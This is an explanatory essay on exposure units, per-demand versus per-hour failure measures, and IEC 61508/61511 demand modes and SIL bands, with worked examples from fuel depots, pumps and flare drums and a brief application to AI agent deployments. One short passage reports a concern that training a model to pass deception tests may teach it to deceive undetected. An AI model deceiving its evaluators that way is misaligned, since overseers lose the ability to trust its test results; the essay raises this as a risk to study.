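# Exposure units and demand modes: from reliability engineering to AI risk models

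## What exposure means in a risk calculation

In reliability engineering, exposure is how much opportunity a system has to fail. An airline can measure it in flights or hours aloft, a road-safety agency in miles driven, and the owner of an emergency valve in the number of times the valve has had to close. The thing they count is the exposure unit. A failure probability means little without one. A one-in-a-thousand chance of failure is good if the unit is a year and terrible if it is a minute. The oil refining and nuclear power industries have had decades to work out which unit suits which machine. For AI systems the choice is still open, and the candidates range from a single model call to an action that changes something outside the computer and that nobody can easily undo.

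Whatever the unit, the calculation has the same form:

expected accidents = exposure × probability of failure per unit of exposure × probability that a failure causes harm

When a fuel depot fills a storage tank, the tank sometimes overflows. *Risk engineering position paper atmospheric storage tanks*, published by the insurance broker Marsh, gives a rate of one overfill in every 3,300 fillings, which it credits to an American operator that it calls reputable but does not name. Suppose a depot makes 660 fillings a year. It should then expect 660 × 1/3,300 = 0.2 overfills a year, or one every five years. Most of these will only cause a spill that has to be cleaned up. If one in 100 catches fire (an invented number, like the 660), the depot should expect 0.002 fires a year, or one every 500 years. A company with 50 such depots has 50 times the exposure and should expect a fire every ten years.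 The world has far more than 50 depots, and Marsh notes that two destructive incidents occurred at fuel terminals six days apart in October 2009, in San Juan and in Jaipur.

The hoses at the same depot need a different exposure unit, hours under pressure, because a pressurised hose can burst at any moment. DNV's *Searching for the source of a hose leak frequency* traces the figures that risk analysts have used. A 1981 study of hazardous installations in the Netherlands gave 4 ruptures per million hours for lightly stressed hoses and 40 per million for heavily stressed ones. At 2,000 hours of pumping a year, that is 0.008 or 0.08 ruptures a year. An analyst who took "per hour" to mean every hour on the calendar would multiply by 8,760 instead and get more than four times as many. The evidence for the Dutch figures is also limited. DNV found that one of the two earlier studies behind them had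 used generic data because there was so little experience with its subject, the transfer of liquefied gas from ships.

Converting every risk to an annual figure makes overfills and ruptures comparable. A former ExxonMobil engineer recommends this in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The essay puts the highest risk that refineries routinely accept from a single source at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death per year, and NASA's limit for crewed spaceflight at a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew per mission. At four missions a year, NASA's limit comes to about 1.5 per cent a year, some 150 times the refinery figure. At one mission every ten years, it is only about four times the refinery figure.

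### Probability per demand and rate per hour

A serious fuel tank overfill usually involves two failures. Someone misreads a gauge or sends fuel to the wrong tank, and then the device that should shut off the flow doesn't work. That device performs a safety function, which is to bring the system to a safe state or keep it there. The rising fuel is a demand, an event that requires the safety function to act. The device sits idle between demands and can be broken for months without any effect.

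Refinery engineers call a failure hidden if nobody notices it until the equipment is needed. MIRI's engineer gives the example of a furnace fuel valve that has stuck open. Nobody notices until the furnace malfunctions and the valve must be shut urgently, and what would have been an expensive shutdown becomes a deadly fire. A flat spare tyre is also a hidden failure, while a flat tyre on a moving car is an evident one because the driver knows at once. For a device that acts only on demand, engineers usually divide failures by demands to get a probability per demand. Equipment that works all the time has no distinct moment at which it succeeds or fails, so they divide failures by hours to get a rate per hour.

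A probability is a unitless number between 0 and 1, whereas a rate has a unit, such as failures per year, and no upper limit. Converting a rate to a probability requires a duration. If the rate λ is constant, the probability of at least one failure within time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.

In *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis*, Güdemann and Ortmeier (2010) match probability per demand to the low-demand mode of IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, and rate per time to its high-demand or continuous mode. They would usually use a rate for a sensor, since it is often active the whole time, and a probability per demand for the activation of a mechanical device, but they think the choice has to be made case by case. In their computer models, a per-demand failure can occur only at a step where a demand is present. Otherwise the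 calculated probabilities would be wrong, and the error can be very large. The sensors in their example send a signal every 10 milliseconds. If a backup unit that the system activates once a day could fail at each of those steps, it would have 8.64 million opportunities to fail per day instead of one.

Some machines need both numbers. An emergency pump in a nuclear plant has to start, and then it has to keep running, perhaps for a day. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, estimated the two separately from the records of US plants between 2006 and 2020. These are their averages for pumps that normally stand idle, with the raw counts in brackets:

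| Failure | Motor-driven pump | Turbine-driven pump |
|---|---|---|
| Does not start | 0.000588 per demand (227 in 410,593 demands) | 0.00532 per demand (105 in 22,512 demands) |
| Stops in the first hour | 0.0000913 per hour (31 in 378,369 hours) | 0.00256 per hour (34 in 15,530 hours) |
| Stops later | 0.00000812 per hour (92 in 19,248,030 hours) | 0.00635 per hour (17 in 4,454 hours) |

If each pump must start and run for 24 hours, the motor-driven pump's start contributes 0.00059 to its probability of failure, the first hour 0.00009 and the other 23 hours together 0.00019. The total is a little under 0.0009, about two thirds of it from the start. The turbine-driven pump has a chance of about 0.005 of not starting, but the 23 hours after the first, at 0.00635 each, add up to 0.146. Its chance of failing at some point in the day is about 14 per cent, nearly all of it from running.

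An analyst who counted only demands would therefore estimate the risk from the motor-driven pump roughly correctly but understate the risk from the turbine-driven pump by a factor of more than 25. A preliminary pump analysis from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had this weakness. It assigned standby pumps only a demand-related failure rate, running pumps only a time-dependent rate, and pumps that alternate between standby and running both rates.

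### The chance of at least one failure

People often confuse the expected number of failures with the chance of seeing any failure at all. The second takes one more step. Let p be the probability of failure at each opportunity. The probability that one opportunity passes safely is 1 − p. If the opportunities are independent, the probability that all n pass safely is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. In every other case there is at least one failure, so

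P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When n times p is small, this is very nearly np, which anyone can work out in their head. Here are both for the fuel depot, with p = 1/3,300:

| Fillings | np | Chance of at least one overfill |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 3.0% |
| 660 | 0.2 | 18.1% |
| 3,300 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 6,600 | 2 | 86.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 95.2% |

The shortcut np overestimates the probability of at least one overfill in a year because it counts a year with two overfills twice. The excess is about 5 per cent of the true value at np = 0.1, 10 per cent at np = 0.2 and 58 per cent at np = 1. Above 1, the product cannot be a probability, but it is still the correct expected number of overfills. For a depot that makes 6,600 fillings, the expected number is two, and the chance of no overfills is about one in seven.

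The same formula links failure rates per hour and failure probabilities per demand. Güdemann and Ortmeier divide a period of time t into k short steps of length δt and give each step a failure probability of λδt, where λ is the failure rate. The probability of a failure within k steps is then 1 − (1 − λδt)^k, which approaches 1 − e^(−λt) as the steps shrink. With one failure per 100 hours and one-second steps, both expressions give about 0.632 after 100 hours and differ by about five parts in ten million. An hourly rate is therefore mathematically equivalent to a probability per opportunity in which each opportunity is a very short time step. In practice, the two differ in whether opportunities arise from the passage of time or from demands on the system.

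### Where the formula breaks down

Independence is the assumption that does the most harm when it is wrong. If 1,000 identical valves each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a freezing night, and they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. If they all contain the same type of seal, which at that temperature either survives in every valve or fails in every valve, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none fail and a 0.1 per cent chance that all 1,000 fail together. Dependence changes how the failures cluster, but np is still the expected number of failures, which is one in both cases, and an upper limit on the chance of at least one failure.

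A common-cause failure is the failure of several units from one shared cause, and it does the most harm when the units are meant to back each other up. If two motor-driven pumps each fail to start with probability 0.000588, and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in three million demands. If one start failure in twenty instead has a cause that disables both pumps, such as the same wrong lubricant, both will fail together about once in 34,000 demands. That is about 85 times as often, and engineers could not detect the increase from either pump's record alone.

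The formula also assumes that p is constant, which is not true of the pumps. The motor-driven pump's hourly failure rate falls by a factor of eleven after the first hour, while the turbine-driven pump's more than doubles. The probability can also change while equipment is idle. If a valve slowly corrodes shut, its probability of failure on demand depends on the time since its last test.

Dividing failures by hours of exposure assumes that every hour at every plant carries the same risk. For turbine-driven pumps, 17 failures in 4,454 hours gives a late-running failure rate of 0.0038 per hour. Ma and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to plant-level data and published an average of 0.00635 per hour. The distribution's 95th percentile is about 2,000 times its 5th, so the industry average is a weak guide to any particular pump.

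A similar problem arises because most recorded demands on standby equipment are tests. Ma and colleagues caution that figures based on tests may not apply to some tasks in a real emergency, such as restarting a pump that has already run. For relief valves they counted only actual demands, which are better evidence but scarce. For one class of safety valve on the reactor coolant system, the record from 1988 to 2020 contains only four demands, with two failures to close. The published estimate of 0.041 per demand therefore depends heavily on the statistical prior that the analysts combined with those four events.

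MIRI's engineer expects a worse version of this in AI. Developers test models for deceptive behaviour, and if they then train a model to pass those tests, they may also be training it to deceive without being detected. The failure rate per test would drop, but the rate in real use might not.

### The amount that can be lost

In finance, by contrast, "exposure" usually means the most that could be lost. A bank that has lent £10 million to a company has an exposure of £10 million. If the company has a 2 per cent chance of defaulting in a year and the bank would recover nothing, the expected loss is £200,000 a year. Refineries calculate financial risks the same way, multiplying the cost of an event by its estimated probability.

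Both quantities can appear in one calculation. Exposure as opportunity comes first and determines how often things go wrong. The amount at stake comes last, after the failure and the harm, and determines the loss from each accident. If a depot doubles its fillings, it should expect twice as many fires. If it instead doubles the value of the fuel and buildings within reach of a fire, it should expect the same number of fires and up to twice the loss from each. Doing both can quadruple the expected loss. Readers of a report that states only that "exposure has doubled" can't tell which of these happened.

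### Four counts for one AI deployment

Refineries and reactors have long records against which to check a choice of unit, while frontier AI labs, the same engineer remarks, have benchmarks. Imagine a company whose AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, make 10 million calls in a month. A call is one request to the model and its reply. In that month the agents produce 5 billion tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, and run for 20,000 agent-hours (an agent-hour is one agent working for one hour). They also take 50,000 consequential actions, such as sending a payment or deleting a customer's records, and ten of those actions do damage.

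That is one failure per million calls, per 500 million tokens, per 2,000 agent-hours or per 5,000 actions, and all four rates are correct for that month. They can give different forecasts when usage changes. Suppose the company switches to a model that writes twice as many tokens before each action, with everything else unchanged. The per-token rate now predicts twenty damaging failures next month, while the per-action rate still predicts ten. Which forecast is closer depends on whether the extra tokens create more opportunities for failure.

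## How IEC 61508 defines low-demand, high-demand and continuous operation

IEC 61508 uses a probability of failure per demand for safety functions that have to act up to about once a year, and a rate of failure per hour for those that have to act more often.

IEC 61508 applies to electrical, electronic and programmable equipment that performs safety functions. This equipment typically consists of a sensor that detects trouble, a small computer that selects a response, and a device, such as a valve, that carries it out. Before the 1980s, simple relays were used instead of the computer. In *Functional safety*, her course compendium at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), Lundteigen (2026) recounts that many engineers distrusted the programmable controllers that came next. Software was harder to check than wiring, and a fault could stay hidden for a long time until an unusual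 condition triggered it.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. The second edition, IEC (2010), is still in force. Four of its seven parts are mandatory and cover general requirements, hardware, software and definitions. The other three offer guidance. Because the standard is not specific to any industry, manufacturers use it to certify products for several industries at once. Committees have derived sector standards from it, including IEC 61511 for process plants such as refineries.

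### Three modes of operation

In low-demand mode, the safety function acts only on demand, and demands occur no more than once a year. An emergency shutdown valve on a gas line, for example, may stay open for years before it has to close because the pressure is out of control.

In high-demand mode, the function also operates only on demand, but demands arise more than once a year. For example, when a worker opens the guard door on a packaging machine to clear a jam, a switch has to stop the blades. This may happen several times a shift.

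In continuous mode, the safety function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. For example, a controller might constantly adjust the cooling of a chemical reactor to prevent a runaway reaction. If the controller fails, the reactor starts to overheat, even if no separate demand occurs.

*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) takes these definitions from IEC 61511. Lundteigen's compendium instead puts a function with exactly one demand a year in high-demand mode, but this difference will rarely matter. More importantly, the mode depends on where the equipment is used. The same model of valve can be in low-demand mode at a plant that needs it once in five years and in high-demand mode at a plant that needs it every month.

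The modes exist because a failure in a shutdown valve, such as the furnace valve, can stay hidden for months, whereas a failure in a machine guard or reactor controller creates danger almost at once. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that engineers therefore want to know how likely the valve is to be in a failed state when a demand comes. For the guard or controller, the useful measure is how often it fails.

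### The safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each a band of required reliability. Low-demand mode uses PFDavg, the average probability that the function fails dangerously when a demand arrives. High-demand and continuous modes use PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. In the table, 10⁻⁵ means one in 100,000, and lowering the exponent by one makes the number ten times smaller.

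| SIL | PFDavg, low-demand mode | PFH, high-demand and continuous mode |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour |

A SIL applies to a whole safety function. A manufacturer can get a controller certified, but whether the shutdown function reaches SIL 2 depends on the sensor, controller and valve together.

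In low-demand mode, if nothing else stands between the failure and the accident, the hazardous event rate (accidents per unit of time that result from failure of the safety function) is

hazardous event rate = demand rate × PFDavg

Lundteigen gives the example of a SIL 2 function with a PFDavg of 0.005. It may fail once in 200 demands, so with one demand a year, the expected result is one accident every 200 years. In high-demand and continuous modes, the measure is PFH, which is already a rate. Lundteigen and Rausand treat PFH as an upper limit on the hazardous event rate in high-demand mode, since someone may find and repair a fault before the next demand.

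The limits in the two columns match if demands come once a year. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000. At one demand a year, a PFDavg of 10⁻² means 10⁻² accidents a year, and dividing by 10,000 gives 10⁻⁶ an hour, the upper limit of SIL 2 in the PFH column. The same division works for every other limit in the table. A SIL 2 function with one demand a year leads to an accident once in 100 to 1,000 years, while one in continuous mode fails dangerously once in about 114 to 1,140 years.

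The match holds only at one demand a year. A SIL 2 shutdown valve that gets one demand every ten years leads to an accident once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. Calculating an accident rate for a low-demand function therefore requires the demand rate as well as the SIL.

The table stops at SIL 4 for practical reasons. According to a note in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 1 of the third edition, the limits of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ represent what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. Simpler systems may do better. Lundteigen reports that some industries rule out even SIL 4 as unrealistic, although railway signalling relies on it.

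Engineers can estimate how fast a valve corrodes, but a mistake in a specification or program is present from the start. IEC's draft accepts that nobody can in general quantify the probability of the systematic failures such mistakes cause. It still lets a company that has met all the standard's requirements claim the target figure. Many of those requirements concern how people work. For example, Part 3 of the 2010 edition highly recommends static analysis (checking code without running it) for certain error-prone parts of a programming language at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but not at SIL 1 or SIL 2. A supplier can therefore claim SIL 3 for a program without anyone having measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour.

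### Hidden faults and proof tests

Operators carry out proof tests to find hidden faults before a demand occurs. They might close the shutdown valve once a year during planned maintenance to see whether it moves. PFDavg depends on how often they run these tests.

Consider a single channel, a function with no backup for any component. Let λ be the rate of dangerous hidden faults and τ the time between proof tests. Assume that λ is constant, each test finds every hidden fault, and technicians repair faults immediately.

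Just after a test, the function certainly works. At a time t after the test, the probability that it has failed is close to λt, as for any constant rate while λt is small. A demand is equally likely to arrive at any moment between two tests, so PFDavg is the average of λt from t = 0 to t = τ:

PFDavg = (1/τ) × ∫₀^τ λt dt = (1/τ) × λτ²/2 = λτ/2

The probability of failure rises almost linearly from 0 to λτ, so its average is about λτ/2.

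Lundteigen and colleagues use hypothetical failure rates that they consider close to handbook values. They assume 1 dangerous hidden fault per million hours in the sensor, 0.1 in the controller and 3 in the valve. Any one of these faults disables the function, so the rates add up to 4.1 per million hours. Putting that total into the formula gives the following.

| Time between proof tests | PFDavg | SIL band |
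|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.036 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.018 | 1 |
| 6 months | 0.0090 | 2 |
| 1 month | 0.0015 | 2 |
| 1 week | 0.00034 | 3 |

The straight-line approximation is good enough here. With yearly tests, it gives an average of 0.0180, compared with the exact value of 0.0177. The last row would not qualify for SIL 3, because IEC 61511 also requires a backup at that level. Weekly testing would probably also wear out the valve.

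As Lundteigen points out, more frequent testing only compensates for poor reliability, by shortening the time that a broken function stays broken. It doesn't improve the equipment itself, so it doesn't change the PFH of a single channel, which is the sum of the failure rates. In this case the PFH is 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band.

Any of the assumptions behind λτ/2 can fail, and some failures are hard to notice. Suppose the yearly test misses one hidden fault in ten, and those faults remain until an overhaul after ten years. The faults that the test finds contribute 0.9 × 0.018, or 0.016, to the average probability of failure on demand. The faults it misses contribute 0.1 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 87,600/2, or 0.018. The total is 0.034, nearly double the original figure. The timing of demands can also raise the probability of failure. If a plant tests its valve every spring and the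 demands come in late winter, the probability is closer to λτ than to λτ/2.

A backup channel helps, but less than multiplying the two channels' average failure probabilities would suggest. If two identical channels fail independently and operators test both at the same time, the probability that both have failed at time t is about (λt)². Its average over the interval is (λτ)²/3, or 0.00043 with yearly tests. Multiplying the separate averages gives (λτ)²/4, which is a quarter too low because both channels are least reliable just before the test. If one fault in twenty has a common cause that disables both channels, these shared faults add about 0.0009, twice the contribution from independent faults.

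### Where the boundary lies

For low-demand mode, the 1998 edition required demands to come no more than once a year and, as a second condition, no more than twice as often as proof tests. A valve with a demand every 15 months, or 0.8 a year, and a proof test every three years meets the first condition but not the second, because twice its test frequency is 0.67 a year. The 1998 rule therefore put it in high-demand mode. If the annual limit is the only condition, it is in low-demand mode.

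Lundteigen and colleagues call the old condition outdated, though many explanations of the standard still include it. They also state it inconsistently. Their formula allows up to two demands per test, but their wording requires at least two tests per demand, which is four times as strict.

The proof-test condition made some sense, because proof tests are useful only if they reveal faults before a demand occurs, and a test every three years does little for a function that has to act every month. A limit of one demand a year that doesn't mention testing is more arbitrary. Lundteigen and Rausand ask their students, as an open question, why that limit was chosen, and they note that PFDavg has also proved usable for part of the high-demand range.

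The current text of IEC 61511, the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026), is more permissive. It allows either PFDavg or PFH for high-demand functions, and Lundteigen and colleagues complain that it gives no guidance on how to choose. The choice can change the result. Suppose the single-channel function above gets two demands a year and a proof test every six months. The same hardware is then in the SIL 2 band by PFDavg and the SIL 1 band by PFH.

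In practice, another rule in IEC 61511 would stop the plant from claiming SIL 2 for the function. Whichever measure the engineers use, a SIL 2 function must be able to tolerate one hardware fault in high-demand or continuous mode, but it can do without a backup in low-demand mode. If demands on a function rise from one a year to two, it may therefore need a second valve.

IEC 61511 also does not specify the period over which engineers should average PFH. The machinery standard IEC 62061 bases it on the useful life of the components, which can be up to 20 years. Lundteigen and colleagues want an industry guideline that would also give credit for successful responses to real demands, because a valve that closes when the pressure rises has in effect been tested.

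### The third edition

IEC circulated drafts of a third edition in February 2025. The draft of Part 4, which contains the definitions, lists low demand mode, high demand mode and continuous demand mode as three separate terms. The draft of Part 1 still has one table of SIL targets for low-demand mode and another for high-demand and continuous modes together, so the choice between per-demand and per-hour targets remains the same.

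The new edition is close to publication. IEC had the final text of Part 2, on hardware, ready for formal approval on 29 May 2026. A standards catalogue still lists Part 1 (IEC, 2026) and Part 3, on software, as in development, with 13 November 2026 as the close of voting and no result shown. The *Standards Development* page of the 61508 Association, an industry group whose members help revise the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

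The drafts also change the position on AI. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI in safety functions. Part 3 of that edition lists properties that safety software should have, such as a correct specification, simplicity and predictable behaviour, and she explains why AI has trouble with each. A trained model's specification is only implicit in its training data, nobody can review its code as they would a conventional program's, and it may behave unexpectedly if the training data were incomplete.

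The 2025 draft of Part 1 divides AI software into three technology classes. The standard applies to class I as it stands, and to class II only with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs such software. Part 1 therefore provides no way for class III software itself to perform a safety function.

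IEC's draft of Part 3 differs from this. Its scope clause seems to include all three classes, but the wording is garbled and looks like an unfinished edit. The catalogue's list of changes for Part 1 still includes the clarification on AI and describes it as mainly a reference to outside guidance. The Part 1 clause doesn't mention language models or any other type of model. Whether a large language model could perform a safety function would depend on the class definitions and on ISO/IEC TS 22440.

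AI can affect a safety function's demand mode even when it is kept out of the function itself. The draft refers readers to the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. In the third case, a dangerous command from the AI is a demand on the safety function. If the AI issues one such command every five years, the function is in low-demand mode, but one a week would put the same unchanged function in high-demand mode.

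## How the accident rate changes as demands become more frequent

Suppose a safety function fails once in 25 years on average and technicians test it every year. With one demand every ten years, demand rate × PFDavg gives 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 accidents a year, or one in 500 years. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* applies the same formula to 100 demands a year and gets two accidents a year. That makes no sense, because the function fails only 0.04 times a year, and each failure can cause at most one accident if someone repairs the function afterward.

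The accident rate therefore grows in proportion to the demand rate only while demands are rare. As demands become frequent, the accident rate levels off at the hardware's failure rate.

### Deriving the hazardous event rate

In a model with a single channel, hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ, and technicians run proof tests at intervals of τ. Demands arrive at random at an average rate δ. The first demand or test after a fault reveals it, and technicians repair it at once.

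If a fault occurs when a time u remains before the next test, it causes an accident if at least one demand arrives within u. For random demands that probability is 1 − e^(−δu). Faults are equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so the share that cause an accident is the average of this probability from u = 0 to u = τ:

(1/τ) × ∫₀^τ (1 − e^(−δu)) du = 1 − (1 − e^(−δτ))/(δτ)

Faults occur at rate λ, so

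hazardous event rate = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−δτ))/(δτ)]

The product δτ is the average number of demands between two tests. When δτ is small, e^(−δτ) is close to 1 − δτ + (δτ)²/2. The bracket then reduces to δτ/2 and the formula to δλτ/2, which is the demand rate times PFDavg. When δτ is large, the bracket approaches 1 and the accident rate approaches λ.

The shutdown function from the previous section has a λ of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 0.036 per year. With yearly tests, the formula gives:

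| Demands a year | Share of faults that cause an accident | Accidents a year | Demand rate × PFDavg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.0017 | 0.0018 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.036 | 1.8 |

Increasing demands from 10 to 100 a year raises the accident rate by only about 10 per cent, because at 10 a year demands already reveal nine out of ten faults before a test does.

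For most low-demand functions, multiplying the demand rate by the average probability of failure on demand gives a good enough estimate of the accident rate. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, say that demands usually occur between once in 10 years and once in 10,000 years. Even with a demand every 10 years and yearly tests, the estimate is only about 3 per cent too high.

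The actual demand rate may be much higher than the designers assumed. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a white paper from the safety consultancy exida, points out that process companies cannot validate their assumption before a plant starts up, and that a wrong assumption can push the accident rate above the tolerable limit. The increase is limited because the accident rate cannot exceed λ. If designers expect one demand in ten years and the plant produces ten a year, demands are 100 times as frequent as planned, but accidents are only about 19 times as frequent.

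King uses a slightly different formula, λ × (1 − e^(−δτ/2)), which comes from a textbook by the safety engineer Trevor Kletz. It treats every fault as occurring halfway between two tests. It has the same two limits, and its result is never more than about 15 per cent higher.

In *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, Tveit (2015) simulated a single channel that takes time to repair. She tested the function ten times per average lifetime, and each repair took 1/200 of a lifetime on average. For a function that lasts 28 years on average, that would be a test every 2.8 years and repairs of about seven weeks. With one demand per test interval, her simulation gave 0.356 accidents per lifetime, and the formula above gives 0.368. The formula's result is slightly high because it ignores the time the function spends broken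 or under repair, when no new fault can start.

### What the ceiling depends on

The accident rate stays below λ only if operators stop the plant while the safety function is under repair. Tveit also simulated a plant that keeps running during repairs. It had about six accidents per lifetime at 1,000 demands per lifetime, and about 51 at 10,000 demands. A plant that shuts down had just under one in both cases. Tveit considers continued running unrealistic for a single channel, but quotes Oliveira's explanation that it can happen after a mild accident, when production resumes before the safety function works again.

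The first failed demand must also lead to a repair, but it may not, because many functions have a backup. If a valve fails to open and a mechanical device relieves the pressure instead, the plant keeps running and the operators may not notice the failure. The fault then persists until the next test. In King's example, each fault would last half a year on average and meet 50 demands, so the backup would have to act twice a year. This rate, which was impossible for accidents, would be correct for demands on the backup.

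Frequent use can also wear out the equipment and raise λ. If each closure of a valve has a 1 in 10,000 chance of damaging it, a hundred closures a year would add 0.01 faults a year to the 0.036 that occur anyway, and the added faults would increase with use. The ceiling applies only to faults that develop with time, so it does not apply to software, whose failures depend on the inputs it receives.

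### Where the two simple formulas cross

Both δλτ/2 and λ are upper limits on the accident rate of a single channel. They are equal when

δλτ/2 = λ, which gives δ = 2/τ

The two formulas give the same accident rate at two demands per test interval, which is also the limit in the second condition for low-demand mode in the 1998 edition of IEC 61508. Below this demand rate, demand rate × PFDavg is the better estimate, and above it λ is. An engineer who switches formulas at this point overestimates the accident rate by at most 76 per cent. The error is greatest at the switch, where the true rate is 0.57λ.

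Creech (2013), in the mailing-list post *SIL ratings to be scrapped?*, describes high-demand mode as starting where the accident rate based on PFD crosses the one based on PFH. As Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand (2011) note in *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?*, the 2010 edition nevertheless dropped the condition about tests but kept the limit of one demand a year. Liu (2014), in *Discrimination of low- and high-demand modes of safety-instrumented systems*, found few explanations for the limit. A podcast from the consultancy Kenexis calls the limit "technically wrong" and argues that test frequency should determine the mode.

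The American guidance quoted in *Are Your SIFs in High Demand?* does use test frequency. It puts a function in high-demand mode if the average time between demands is less than twice the test interval, so a function that has to act every ten years must be tested at least every five to stay out of that mode. This condition is four times as strict as the 1998 one. At the American boundary, demand rate × PFDavg overestimates the accident rate by only 17 per cent.

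### A flare drum with 2 to 20 demands a year

Lundteigen and colleagues use the example of a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare to show how much the choice of measure matters. The drum's outlet stays closed until the pressure reaches a set point. A pressure sensor, a controller and a valve, whose fault rates add up to 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, then have to open it. If they fail, a mechanical device should open at a slightly higher pressure.

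The tolerable frequency of accidents in this example is one in 10,000 years. The published requirements imply that the mechanical device fails once in 100 demands, so the safety function may fail to respond 0.01 times a year. The required PFDavg is 0.01 divided by the number of demands. Lundteigen and colleagues expected two to five demands a year and extended the calculation to 20 as an illustration:

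| Demands a year | Required PFDavg | Required SIL | Proof tests needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 | 9 |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 2 | 18 |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 36 |

The required PFH stays at 0.01 failures a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, whether the drum vents twice or 20 times a year. This rate is in the SIL 1 band.

The lower SIL does not make the target easier to meet. The function's own failure rate is 0.036 a year, 3.6 times the limit, so the design fails by PFH however often technicians test it. It passes by PFDavg if they run 1.8 tests per demand. Both calculations are pessimistic, because PFH leaves out the benefit of finding faults through tests and PFDavg leaves out the benefit of finding them through demands. The full formula includes both benefits and gives a requirement of about 1.4 tests per demand, or 29 a year at 20 demands a year.

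Lundteigen and colleagues consider such frequent testing unrealistic. If the tolerable frequency were ten times lower, the function would need 18 tests per demand, or 359 tests a year at 20 demands a year. Better hardware is more practical. A function with a λ of 0.01 a year would meet the original target at any demand rate without proof tests.

In King's example of a flare drum from an oil and gas project, the project team expected another low-demand safety function until operations staff estimated 22 demands a year. A bursting disc and a rupture pin valve back up the function, and each fails once in 100 demands. With these backups, a further factor of 0.2 and a target of one accident in a million years, the function can fail up to 0.05 times a year, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is SIL 1. A low-demand calculation would have required a PFDavg of 0.0023, which is SIL 2. King concludes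 that the company would have paid more to design, install and maintain a SIL 2 function that it did not need.

His method leaves out the demand rate once a function is in high-demand mode. He starts from the failure of the function and counts only the protection that remains. High-demand functions are uncommon in process plants but not negligible. In the five sets of plant and project data he collected, 8 of 273 safety functions were in high-demand mode.

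### The jump at one demand a year

When demands on a function rise from 0.9 to 1.1 a year, its accident rate hardly changes, but it moves from low-demand to high-demand mode and has to meet a different requirement. Suppose it needs SIL 3 and nobody tests it for 20 years (175,200 hours). In low-demand mode, λτ/2 has to be below 10⁻³, so λ has to be below 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. In high-demand mode, λ only has to be below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a limit almost nine times looser.

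The error here is in the low-demand requirement, which is calculated as if a hidden fault lasted ten years on average, through ten demands, although the first demand would reveal it. At one demand a year, a function that just meets the low-demand limit causes an accident about once in 10,500 years. One that just meets the high-demand limit causes an accident about once in 1,200 years, which is still within the SIL 3 target of one in 1,000 years at that demand rate.

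With frequent tests, the jump goes the other way. These are the highest fault rates that SIL 3 allows a single channel, leaving aside the separate rule that requires a backup:

| Time between proof tests | Low-demand limit on λ, per hour | High-demand limit on λ, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 year | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |

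A function tested monthly has to become 27 times more reliable once it faces more than one demand a year. The two limits agree only if the function is tested about every two years, because the crossing at 2/τ then falls at one demand a year.

### One measure for both modes

Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the distinction between low and high demand somewhat arbitrary. He would assess both modes using either the hazardous event rate or a PFDavg that depends on the demand rate, and keep PFH mainly for continuous mode. This removes the jump between modes, because both measures change smoothly as demands become more frequent.

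The hazardous event rate is the easier of the two to interpret. Dividing it by the demand rate gives a PFDavg that takes demands into account. For the shutdown function with yearly tests, this PFDavg falls from 0.017 at 0.1 demands a year to 0.013 at one, 0.0032 at ten and 0.00036 at 100. The same valve moves from the SIL 1 band to the SIL 3 band only because demands are more frequent, even though accidents become 20 times as frequent.

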